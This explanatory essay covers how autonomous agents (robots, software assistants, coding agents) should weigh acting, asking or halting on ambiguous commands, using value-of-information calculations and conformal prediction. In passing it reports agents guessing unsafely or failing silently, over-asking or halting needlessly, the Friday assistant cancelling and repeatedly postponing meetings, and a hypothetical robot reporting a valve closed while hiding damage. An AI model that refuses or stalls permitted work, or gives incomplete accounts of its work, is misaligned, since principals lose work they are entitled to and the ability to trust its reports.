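# How autonomous agents should act on ambiguous commands when clarification is costly

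## The choice between acting, asking and halting

An autonomous agent carries out commands without a person steering each step. When a command is unclear, the agent can act on a guess, ask what the command meant, or stop. Asking is nearly always right when an answer is quick and free. The choice is harder when asking is slow, expensive or dangerous, or when nobody can answer. Robots underground, spacecraft, soldiers out of radio contact, and software agents whose users are asleep often work under these conditions.

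For example, a robot in the flooded basement of an industrial plant might receive a radio command from its operator, who is outside the building, to "close the valve by the pump". The operator's drawing shows one valve there, but the robot's camera shows two, on either side of the pump and about equally close to it. One controls the water still rising in the basement, and the other supplies cooling water to a machine running upstairs. Thick concrete weakens the radio link, so a photograph would take several minutes to send and a short text message sometimes needs three attempts.

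### Agents, principals and unclear commands

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The plant robot fits this definition because its gripper is a tool. Without the words "AI system", the definition would also fit a lieutenant who commands a platoon.

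The principal is the person or organisation whose command the agent is carrying out. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Third parties' interests count, but they give no orders. In the plant, the operator is the principal and the people running the machine upstairs are third parties. An agent may have several principals at once. Claude's are Anthropic, the companies that build products on the model, and the users of those products. The companies are often not following the conversation as it happens, so the person who wrote a command may not be the one who can answer a question about it.

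A command is ambiguous when it has at least two plausible readings that call for different actions. If both valves sat on the same pipe, one behind the other, closing either would stop the water, so the command would not be ambiguous and the robot would not need to ask. A command is underspecified when it leaves out information the agent needs to succeed. "Set the pump to the usual pressure" has only one reading, but a robot that has never worked in this plant cannot carry it out.

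Not every paper distinguishes ambiguous commands from those with missing information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls both "underspecified", and its vaguest test commands are phrases like "the old one" that match several objects, which is the valve problem in a software setting. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them and includes both versions of the same tasks. For a task that asks for the number of lines in a file, the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, while the version with missing information names the file but doesn't say what to produce.

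The distinction affects how long the question has to be. An ambiguous command gives the agent a list of candidates, so it can ask a question as short as "left or right?", but a missing pressure setting provides no such list. Ji and colleagues found a similar difference in coding agents, which asked more often as the target became less certain, but not steadily more often as the intention became vaguer. They think this is probably because only a missing target gives the agent a well-formed question.

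The evidence is less clear on whether ambiguous or missing information does more damage. In *LHAW*, a benchmark of long office and coding tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) noticed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident mistakes, whereas removing a phrase entirely could alert them to the gap. Huang and colleagues found instead that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. But nobody answered the agents' questions in those runs, so an agent that spotted the gap and waited for a reply could not succeed. When Huang and colleagues estimated how much full answers would have helped, the disadvantage of missing information shrank for context and reversed for goals, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

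### What can be missing

Pu and colleagues examined how agents failed on 33 simulated workplace tasks and sorted the missing information into four kinds. The office examples below are theirs.

| Missing | In the office | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." Of what, and for whom? | "Deal with the pump." |
| Constraint: limits and rules on how to do it | "Book a reasonable flight." On what budget? | "Close the valve", with no word on how hard to force a stuck one |
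| Input: the data, file or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one, and where is it? | "Follow the shutdown list", with two lists on file |
| Context: background that the principal takes for granted | "Send the report to the team." Which team? | "Close it when the others are out", with no word on who they are |

The gaps do different kinds of harm. Huang and colleagues, who count inputs as part of context, ran 48 tasks on five language models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Agents used the most tokens (short pieces of text) when context was unclear, about 66,600 more per run than with full instructions, probably in part because they searched through candidate sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance with the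 rules the principal had in mind by 73 points.

That last result is the most worrying. A missing goal tends to show because the work stops or comes out plainly wrong. But an agent can finish a job despite a missing constraint, and the principal may not look any further. For example, a robot might crack a valve's stem while closing it and report only that the valve is closed, and someone might not find the damage until a week later.

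### What a question costs

Clarification is information from the principal, usually in answer to a question, that narrows down what the command meant. Pu and colleagues identify three drawbacks: it interrupts the human, it delays the work, and too many questions reduce the human's confidence in the agent. For robots in the field, clarification also adds load to the communications link, and transmitting at all can be dangerous.

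The oldest concern about asking is that it interrupts people. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, Asker of Questions*, studied a remotely operated robot that asked its human user for help with perception and reasoning. The dialogue helped users understand the robot's difficulties, but human help was a limited resource that needed careful management. Some interruptions are also more disruptive than others. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) describes an experiment in which a participant juggles two tasks while a robot tries to work out which station the person is heading for, so that it can bring the right pen. The robot can ask, and the experiment tests whether a question is more disruptive at close range, in the middle of a task, or when the answer gives the robot little information.

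Asking a question can waste time or save it. The World Economic Forum's *This algorithm lets robots ask you a question if you've confused them* (2017) reports on a Brown University robot that fetches objects on request and asks only when it is unsure. Eric Rosen, one of its developers, explained that a question wastes time when the robot is certain, but that in an ambiguous case a mistake can waste more. The harm from waiting also depends on what happens in the meantime, such as water rising in a basement.

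Bandwidth, the amount of information a link can carry in a given time, affects how an agent can ask for clarification. If the agent finds two valves where the operator's drawing shows one, sending a photograph would make the problem obvious but tie up the link for minutes. The question "Left or right valve?" would arrive quickly but might confuse the operator.

Pu and colleagues take the loss of trust as a premise. Anthropic evidently shares the concern, since it lists asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs among the faults of an overcautious model. Silence also damages trust. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), people whose robots dropped out of contact described a breach that later good service only partly repaired. One participant would go back to "half trust", knowing the robot could cut out again.

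A patrol or submarine that transmits a question also gives anyone with a direction finder a chance to locate it, even if no answer comes back.

An agent over-asks when it seeks clarification that is not worth the trouble of getting, and under-asks when it fails to seek clarification that is.

### Five ways a channel can be restricted

"Poor communications" covers several conditions that call for different behaviour. A narrow channel carries little data at a time, which favours short questions with fixed options. A slow channel, such as one between Earth and Mars, may carry plenty of data but delays the answer, so the agent does better to ask early and bundle its questions. With an intermittent channel, the agent has to save its questions until the connection returns, and it cannot infer much from silence, since a missing reply may mean a refusal, a distracted operator or a lost message.

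Agents that share a channel for clarification can overload it even when each has good reason to ask. In December 2025, a power failure that affected 130,000 customers at its height, according to Fortune (2025), put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote human to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the failure. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Each request may well have been sensible for the car that sent it, but it delayed every car behind it in the queue.

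An agent cannot ask for clarification when the channel is closed, either because no signal gets through or because the agent is under orders to keep silent. It then has only its own judgement and any fallback rule agreed in advance for when it cannot reach the principal.

The robot in the basement has a low-bandwidth, intermittent link to its operator, who is also dealing with other problems in the plant that day.

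### The basic choices and the mixed ones

An agent that acts on its best guess takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it currently believes the command means. This may not be the action that fits the most likely interpretation. Suppose a robot is told to close a valve and thinks the operator probably meant the left one. If wrongly closing the left valve would wreck a machine, and wrongly closing the right one would waste a minute, the robot may do better to try the right valve first.

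Agents also guess without noticing it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI systems that research a topic and write up the results, sorts their responses to incomplete requests into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. Only the first two involve a decision about the gap. Guessing at a target is often unsafe. In the runs where Ji and colleagues' coding agents acted, 67.9 per cent ended safely when the command named a unique target, compared with 8.6 per cent when the target was at its vaguest.

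Halting means stopping the task and moving to, or staying in, a state meant to do little harm while the agent waits. The agent needs to tell the principal that it has halted. Ji and colleagues found that when agents stopped, they almost never refused outright. They either asked a usable question or in effect failed silently, neither doing the task nor asking about it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, gives no credit for stopping partway without telling the user.

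Most real situations leave room for something in between.

The agent can do the clear part of the command first. The robot can drive to the pump and clear the debris from around both valves before it knows which one to turn. This works only if the clear part does not commit the agent to anything in the unclear part. Liu and colleagues describe software travel agents that are told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The instruction to cancel is clear, so the agent cancels the flight, then discovers that no suitable seat exists, leaving the traveller without a flight.

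The robot can also take a reversible step first, such as reading the tag on each valve, or giving one a quarter turn and watching the water level. The Brown robot moves its gripper over the object it thinks the person wants and asks "this one?", so the person only has to answer yes or no. Reversible steps are common in software. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its developer interface appeared irreversible.

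Letting an agent take reversible actions without asking is a poor rule when the user is available to answer. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, quotes an instruction from the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request and stop only for destructive ones or real changes of scope. The stated reason is that the user is not watching and cannot answer. But Milco was watching, could answer, and was tired of seeing the agent set off in directions nobody had approved. The complaint is fair, because the principal still has to spend time noticing and undoing a reversible mistake.

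A third possibility is to announce a plan and proceed: "Closing the left valve in two minutes unless you object." The operator needs to reply only to object, which suits a busy person and a low-bandwidth link. This works much less well on an intermittent link, because the robot may mistake a lost message for consent.

Finally, the agent can ask and keep working, provided it has other useful work that does not depend on the answer. The robot sends its question and lays out a drainage hose while it waits for the reply. Huang and colleagues recommend that agents settle an open requirement before taking any action that depends on it, which leaves them free to do other work in the meantime.

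### Halting has its own costs

Ji and colleagues point out that halting rather than guessing is often the safe outcome when a command is vague and a mistake would spread through shared systems. The halted task can usually be done later, such as sending a file on Tuesday instead of Monday.

Other situations get worse while the agent stands still. During the San Francisco power failure, Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some of them were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the jam might have meant moving particular cars first. Stopping may have been reasonable for each car, but it helped to trap others. Standing still also drains the battery. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock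 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Those cars were stopped by traffic rather than an unclear command, but a robot waiting for an answer also uses up its charge.

Where and when the agent stops also matters. A car that halts in the middle of a junction is more dangerous than one that halts at the kerb. Anthropic compares its model to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation before it starts rather than stop halfway through, since an unfinished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting.

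Anthropic's constitution says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe. It also calls stopping a "null action" that will rarely do harm, but that remark concerns the narrower case in which Anthropic itself orders the model to stop and wants the order to work reliably. The remark is a reason for an agent to obey a stop command. It gives much less support to an agent that stops on its own because it could not tell which valve the operator meant, especially when water in the basement has nearly reached the pump's motor.

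## What a question is worth and what it costs

With the water close to the pump's motor, the robot has to decide whether to ask the operator a question. That depends on how much better it can expect to do with an answer than without one, which decision theorists call the value of information. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard devoted an article to the idea, *Information Value Theory* (1966). It follows from their work that the robot should ask when the information is worth more than it costs to get.

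### The rule applied to two valves

The calculation starts from the agent's belief, a probability for each reading of the command. Suppose the robot assigns 0.8 to the left valve and 0.2 to the right. (Estimating these probabilities is a separate and difficult problem.) The calculation also needs utilities, numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. Say that closing the valve the operator meant is worth 10, closing the other one −30, and halting 0.

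The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities under the different readings, weighted by the probability of each reading. Closing the left valve has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and closing the right one has an expected utility of −22. If the robot doesn't ask, its best option is to close the left valve, so the value of deciding now is 2.

Suppose the operator is certain to answer correctly and at once. The robot will then close the intended valve and gain 10. The answer raises the expected result from 2 to 10, so the question is worth 8. The robot should ask if the delay, the battery use and the interruption to the operator together reduce the result by less than 8.

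Few real answers settle a matter completely, so the general rule averages over the possible answers. In notation close to that of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b given y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's belief, θ is one reading of the command, and U(θ, a) is the utility of action a if the principal meant θ. The first line is the value of deciding now. For the second, the agent considers each answer y that question q might bring, works out its updated belief and the value of its best action under that belief, and weights these values by how likely each answer is. It asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth its cost, the agent takes the best action on its present belief, which may be to halt.

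A free answer can never make an ideal agent worse off on average, because the agent could ignore it and act as it would have anyway. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) contains a lemma to this effect for perfect information. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove a version for agents that talk to their users. Their proof assumes that the question changes only what the agent knows, not its options or their payoffs. That assumption fails when water is rising, because the options or payoffs can change while the agent waits for an answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that the same rule covers questions asked partway through a task, but an answer can lose value as the work continues.

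An answer can also be worthless even if it is true and prompt. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) formally states that information has no positive value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authority or what its actions are worth. If the robot would close the same valve whatever the pump's age, it has no reason to ask how old the pump is, even if it is very unsure.

The value of asking about the valves depends on how sure the robot already is. Closing the likelier valve is better than halting only if the robot is more than 75% confident that it is the right one. Below that threshold, a robot that didn't ask would halt and gain nothing, so a definite answer is worth the full 10. Above it, the answer's value falls by 0.4 for each extra percentage point of confidence, reaching zero when the robot is certain. If halting loses 5 because the water keeps rising, the robot should act on less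 confidence, and the threshold drops to 62.5%.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz derived thresholds of this kind in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which describes a Microsoft Research program called LookOut. LookOut scanned each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

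Leaving questions aside, there are four possible outcomes, since the program can act or not and the user can want the service or not. The expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are each a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. Acting is better to the right of the point where the lines cross. The probability at that point is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want the service, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of acting when the user does. For the valves, it is 30 / (30 + 10), the 0.75 found above.

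Asking adds a third line, usually flatter than the line for acting. A needless question annoys the user less than an unwanted appointment, but when the user does want the appointment, asking is worth less than making it. The three lines produce two thresholds. The agent should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one.

Suppose the plant has only one valve, and the robot is unsure whether the operator wants it closed at all. The payoffs are as before, and leaving the valve alone is worth 0. Suppose also that a question costs 3 and its answer removes all doubt. The robot should then leave the valve alone if the probability that the operator wants it closed is below 0.3, ask if it is between 0.3 and 0.9, and close the valve if it is above 0.9. If the question costs 5, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.5 and about 0.83. At a cost of 7.5, the range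 disappears, and the robot is back to a single threshold of 0.75. When questions cost more, the agent should act on weaker evidence but also ignore faint hints that it would otherwise have checked.

Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with the situation. An unwanted appointment is a greater nuisance to someone absorbed in other work, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act with less certainty. LookOut also reduced the harm of a wrong guess by opening the calendar to the most likely week when it could not identify a day, and leaving the rest to the user.

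### Why confidence alone is a poor trigger

How confident an agent should be before it acts without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A simpler design has the agent act whenever its confidence passes a fixed level, say 80 per cent, and ask otherwise, but this leaves out the harm. The table keeps the two-valve example, where asking has a cost of 5 and settles which valve is meant, and changes only the harm done by closing the wrong valve.

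| Loss from closing the wrong valve | Act without asking above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58% |
| 30 | 87.5% |
| 300 | 98.4% |

A robot that asks only when its confidence is below 80 per cent would question the operator needlessly in the first case and take a bad risk in the third, even if its confidence were perfectly accurate in both.

An agent can also choose questions by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce its uncertainty. This has a similar flaw, because it counts reductions in uncertainty that don't matter to the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared this approach with their agent, REVOIR, which uses a language model to estimate the value of information. REVOIR and a version that pursues information gain instead both answered ambiguous factual questions for a simulated user. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55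 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The other version asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54. Since the scores were almost the same, REVOIR's advantage was mainly that it asked the user fewer questions.

The difference was larger in the second test, where an agent plans household tasks such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences. REVOIR, given examples of other users, satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six percentage points. An ideal agent would never do worse with more answers, so the agent that always asked presumably used its answers poorly.

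### Answers that are late, wrong or unnecessary

The robot's radio link is unreliable. Suppose only half of replies arrive in time, and the robot otherwise acts on its guess. The expected result of asking is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2, or 6, so the question is worth 4 instead of 8. If asking costs 5, the robot should close the left valve without asking. With a reliable link, it should have asked, given the same cost and uncertainty. An agent with poor communications should therefore ask less often, even when sending a message costs no more.

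The reply can also be wrong, because the operator is working from a drawing that shows only one valve. If the operator names the wrong valve one time in ten, the question is worth 4.6, again less than a cost of 5. If the operator says "left", the robot can be 97 per cent sure and go ahead. If the operator says "right", the answer conflicts with what the robot already believed and raises its confidence in the right-hand valve to only 69 per cent, so it should halt or check before turning anything.

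*CAPTURE* (2026), on assistants that remember their users' preferences, gives a rule of thumb for a simpler case, where all mistakes cost the same and answers are equally likely to be wrong in either direction. The agent should ask only if its chance of being wrong exceeds the user's chance of being wrong plus the cost of the question, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If the agent has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and the user has a 10 per cent chance, the agent should ask only if the question costs less than a tenth as much as a mistake.

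Sometimes the robot will get the information without asking. Suppose the operator is watching a pressure gauge and would notice a wrong valve at once, so that a mistake reduces the value of the outcome by only 3 and the robot still gets the job done. Acting on the guess is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7, or 9.4, and a perfect answer could add only 0.6. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let their simulated users correct a bad answer after the fact, and compared the total number of questions and corrections with and without this option. With the small model, the option lowered the total for REVOIR but raised it for the other methods. The calculation also depends on the penalty assigned to a correction, and a user as weary of corrections as Milco was would set it well above 3.

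The agent may also be able to find the answer itself, for example by reading the tags on the valves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares asking with searching when several tasks depend on one person. A search uses the agent's time but leaves the person free to help with the other tasks. Each failed search makes the next one a little less likely to succeed, so an agent that starts by searching may still end up asking.

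### How long to wait for a reply

An agent that has asked a question must decide how long to wait. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call a plan for this a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H(5)A for a strategy in which the agent hands the decision to a human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. D stands for an action, such as postponing a meeting, that allows more time but has a downside. HDA therefore means that the agent asks, postpones, and decides alone if there is still no reply.

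A research group at the University of Southern California learned from its own software assistants' mistakes that an agent needs a strategy for when its user doesn't answer. The assistants, all named Friday, managed the members' meetings. An early version learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask, but after asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One Friday then reached the limit and mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

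The time limit failed because Friday applied it whether or not it was fit to make the decision. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a calculation based on four things: how good the user's decision and the agent's own would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, what the delay costs everyone, and what it costs to buy time. For a strategy of asking and then deciding alone at time T, the expected utility is

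∫ P(t) × [Q(user) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

where the integral runs from 0 to T, P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision, and W is the cost of having waited.

In the plant, the robot's own guess is worth 2 and the operator's answer 10. If the chance of a reply in any given minute is one in four, another minute of waiting gains 2 on average. If each minute costs only 1, the robot should wait as long as it takes, because the same calculation applies after every minute. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that, with a steady chance of reply and delay costs that do not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the human. A deadline makes sense when each minute of waiting costs more than the last. If the first minute costs 0.5, the second 1 and the third 1.5, rising at the same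 rate, the robot should act by itself after about four minutes. It should also give up sooner if the lack of a reply makes a dead link more likely, because the chance of a reply is then lower than it assumed.

Delaying to give the user more time to reply helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely, since an attentive user will answer without the extra time and an absent one will not answer even with it. The right number of delays depends on the situation.

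The best strategy varied from meeting to meeting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a utility of 14.8 if the agent Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked first and then decided, and −277 if it waited indefinitely for the user. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first added no utility.

Ten people used the new system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating the earlier disasters. It planned whole sequences of actions, so it tended to choose one long postponement over many short ones. It could postpone the same meeting at most three times.

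As the cost of rescheduling a meeting rose, Friday asked its user more often at first, and then less often. When the cost was low, mistakes hardly mattered, and when it was very high, Friday could safely decide to leave the meeting where it was.

### A test with language models

Dong and colleagues applied the value of information to agents built on language models. The model first assigns probabilities to a set of possible intentions. For each of a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, it then predicts how the user would reply under each intention and re-estimates the probabilities given each reply. The agent subtracts the cost of asking from each question's expected benefit and asks the best question if the result is positive. It repeats this process until no question has a positive result or it has used up its allowance.

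They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind, where a correct answer earns 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, where a correct answer earns 10
- choosing among three flights for a traveller after seeing five of that person's earlier choices
- shopping online from a request with details such as size or colour removed

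The first two make up a "mixed" game of 20 Questions, which tests whether an agent asks more when more is at stake. Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that never asked, agents that asked a fixed number of questions, agents told to ask when they felt unsure, and agents that asked until their confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the fixed numbers and the thresholds separately for each task and cost, which a deployed agent could not do.

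The method matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In the mixed game, with a penalty of 0.01 points per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. These scores are presumably from GPT-4.1, since Gemini's scores at the same penalty were lower and closer together. Gemini's results at five penalty levels show where the method does and doesn't work.

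| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Rival's score | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The second column supports the case against fixed thresholds, because the best rival kept changing as the cost of a question rose. A threshold fixed at 0.9 was the best rival only at the two lowest costs.

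Dong and colleagues say the gain of 1.36 points occurs in "high-cost settings", but it comes from the middle of the cost range. At the two highest costs their method lost. In the last row, an agent that asked nothing scored 0, and theirs scored lower because it asked questions whose cost exceeded their benefit. If its estimates had been accurate, it would have followed the rule and asked nothing. The estimates were evidently too high, perhaps because the highest of several rough estimates tends to be an overestimate. The agent therefore asked too many questions where the cost of asking was highest, which is a poor sign for robots with bad connections.

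### Where the numbers come from, and what they leave out

Someone has to supply the utilities. LookOut came with default values, which users could change, or they could set the two thresholds directly. Scerri and colleagues found that people could not easily express what they knew as numbers, so they let users set prohibitions instead, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ask users only how many words they are willing to read and write, then have a language model score each possible action against each possible intention. This is convenient, but a model that has misunderstood the user also estimates how much the misunderstanding matters.

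Rough utilities are often good enough, though. With a belief of 0.8, if asking carries a penalty of 5 and gets a fully reliable answer, the robot should ask whenever the loss from closing the wrong valve exceeds 15. It does not need to know whether that loss is 30 or 300. The method is less reliable when a loss has no clear upper limit or is irreversible.

Errors in the belief can do more damage. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure of the left valve when the evidence justifies only 80 per cent. It values an answer that would settle the question at 2 when the answer is really worth 8, so it does not ask. An overconfident agent asks too rarely and cannot detect the error from its own calculation. Dong and colleagues compared their models' confidence with how often the models were right. The confidence was reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes would matter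 more.

Both of the recent methods also look only one question ahead, because the number of possible conversations grows too fast to examine them all. This can make useful questions look worthless. For example, an operator may not know which valve is which, but have maintenance records showing whether someone swapped the labels in spring and whether someone swapped them in autumn. Two swaps cancel out, so if each swap is as likely as not, learning about only one leaves the robot as unsure as before. Looking one question ahead, the robot values each question at zero and asks neither, although the two answers together would tell it which valve is which.

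The hardest problem to fix is a reading that the agent never considered. REVOIR used five possible intentions at a time in its question-answering test, and Dong and colleagues gave their agents the possible actions and questions in advance. Suppose the operator actually means a third valve, which is underwater. The robot has given that reading no probability, so its calculations leave out the danger, and "Left or right?" gives the operator no way to mention it. A crude remedy is to set aside some probability for "neither". If the robot reserves 5 per cent and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, closing the left valve is worth 0.4 instead of 2, barely better than halting.

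## Detecting that a command has more than one reading

So far, the example has assumed the robot's 80 per cent belief in the left valve. A real agent has to estimate that number itself, often using a language model that gives confident-sounding answers to almost anything. It also has to identify the kind of doubt behind the other 20 per cent, because the operator can resolve only some kinds.

### Doubt about meaning and other doubts

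Suppose the operator says "close the leaking valve". The command has one reading, but spray hides the leak, and the robot again assigns the left valve a probability of 80 per cent. Asking what the operator meant would not help, because the operator is outside the building and has less information about the leak than the robot. The robot should move its camera to get a better view. The robot may also have identified the right valve but be uncertain whether its gripper can turn it, which is uncertainty about its own skill.

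Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give this distinction a mathematical form. For the usual logarithmic penalty, the expected loss of a prediction is the sum of three terms:

Σ p(z) × H(p_z) + [H(p) − Σ p(z) × H(p_z)] + D(p ‖ q)

Here z is a reading of the command and p(z) is its probability. H is entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when the outcome is certain. The distribution p_z covers the possible correct outcomes if the principal meant z, and p covers them when the meaning is unknown. The model's prediction is q. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the meaning were known. The bracketed term, specification uncertainty, is the expected gain from learning the meaning. It equals the value of a perfect answer to a clarifying question when only prediction error is at stake. The last term measures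 how far the model's prediction is from the truth, and only a better model reduces it.

Both valve commands have a total entropy of 0.72 bits, but this is all specification uncertainty for "the valve by the pump" and none of it is for "the leaking valve". An agent needs hypotheses about what the principal might have meant to tell the two apart, because the total alone cannot distinguish them.

Vashurin and colleagues got these hypotheses by having a language model write five possible clarifications of each input. Several smaller models then answered each version. One test used AmbigQA, a collection of real questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. They measured the chance that a random ambiguous question would receive a higher uncertainty score than a random clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Total uncertainty, computed without the clarifications, scored between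 0.49 and 0.50. Specification uncertainty scored between 0.60 and 0.67, which means it still put 33 to 40 percent of the pairs in the wrong order.

Specification uncertainty had a smaller advantage over ordinary total uncertainty when the researchers cut a key fact out of a passage, scoring 0.77 to 0.79 against 0.73 to 0.78. A missing fact apparently makes a model unsure in a way that any measure detects, whereas a model can answer one reading of an ambiguous question with full confidence.

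### Conformal prediction

KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*, turns a language model's confidence into a decision to act or ask, even if that confidence is inaccurate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from the model's past record:

1. The developers collect a calibration set of 400 scenarios. Each contains an instruction, a description of the scene and the action the person really wanted.
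2. For each scenario, the language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, as if answering a multiple-choice question.
3. The score for a scenario is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
4. The developers choose a success rate, say 85 per cent, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. They take the 341st, because 85 per cent of 401 rounds up to 341. This quantile is q.
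5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the model gives the left valve 0.62, the right valve 0.30, a valve further along the pipe 0.05, and "not listed" 0.03. If q is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25, so the left and right valves remain and the robot asks "left or right?" If q is 0.60, the cut-off is 0.40, so only the left valve remains and the robot closes it.

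The model's confidence is the same in both cases, but it performed differently in calibration. With a cut-off of 0.40, the correct option scored below the cut-off in only about 15 per cent of the calibration scenarios, so the robot can drop an option that scores 0.30. Requiring a higher success rate lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask more questions. A cut-off above 0.62 would leave no options, and the robot would have to call for help without a shortlist.

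### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set will contain the correct option at least as often as the developers specified. If the person always picks the correct option when the robot offers it, the robot's plans succeed at least that often. Ren and colleagues add a margin because the 400 scenarios they use for calibration might be unusually easy. To be 99 per cent sure of reaching 85 per cent, they have to calibrate for roughly 89 per cent.

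The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are very inaccurate. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B, yet KnowNo still reached the target with it. The robot asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent when it used Google's PaLM 2. With a weak model, the robot therefore has to ask extra questions to make up for the model's errors, which is a problem if its messages often fail to get through.

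The basic method treats scenarios as independent, but in a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues handle this by calibrating on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action in each sequence.

The other assumptions are harder to meet in the basement. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but a flooded plant may look nothing like those examples. The text description of the scene must include every relevant object, and the robot must be able to carry out the action it selects. The person must also answer correctly, but an operator with an out-of-date drawing may not.

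Even when all of this holds, the guarantee is an average over scenarios, so a robot can meet it while often failing at unusual commands, which may well be the dangerous ones. For example, a robot that succeeds at 90 per cent of routine commands and 40 per cent of unusual ones still averages 85 per cent if nine commands in ten are routine.

The method also does not account for the burden of asking or the harm from a mistake. With a cut-off of 0.40, the robot closes the left valve at 62 per cent confidence. Under the earlier payoffs of 10 for the correct valve and −30 for the wrong one, that action has an expected payoff of −5.2, so halting would be better. With a cut-off of 0.25, the robot asks for clarification regardless of whether the answer takes a second or an hour.

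### KnowNo on real robots

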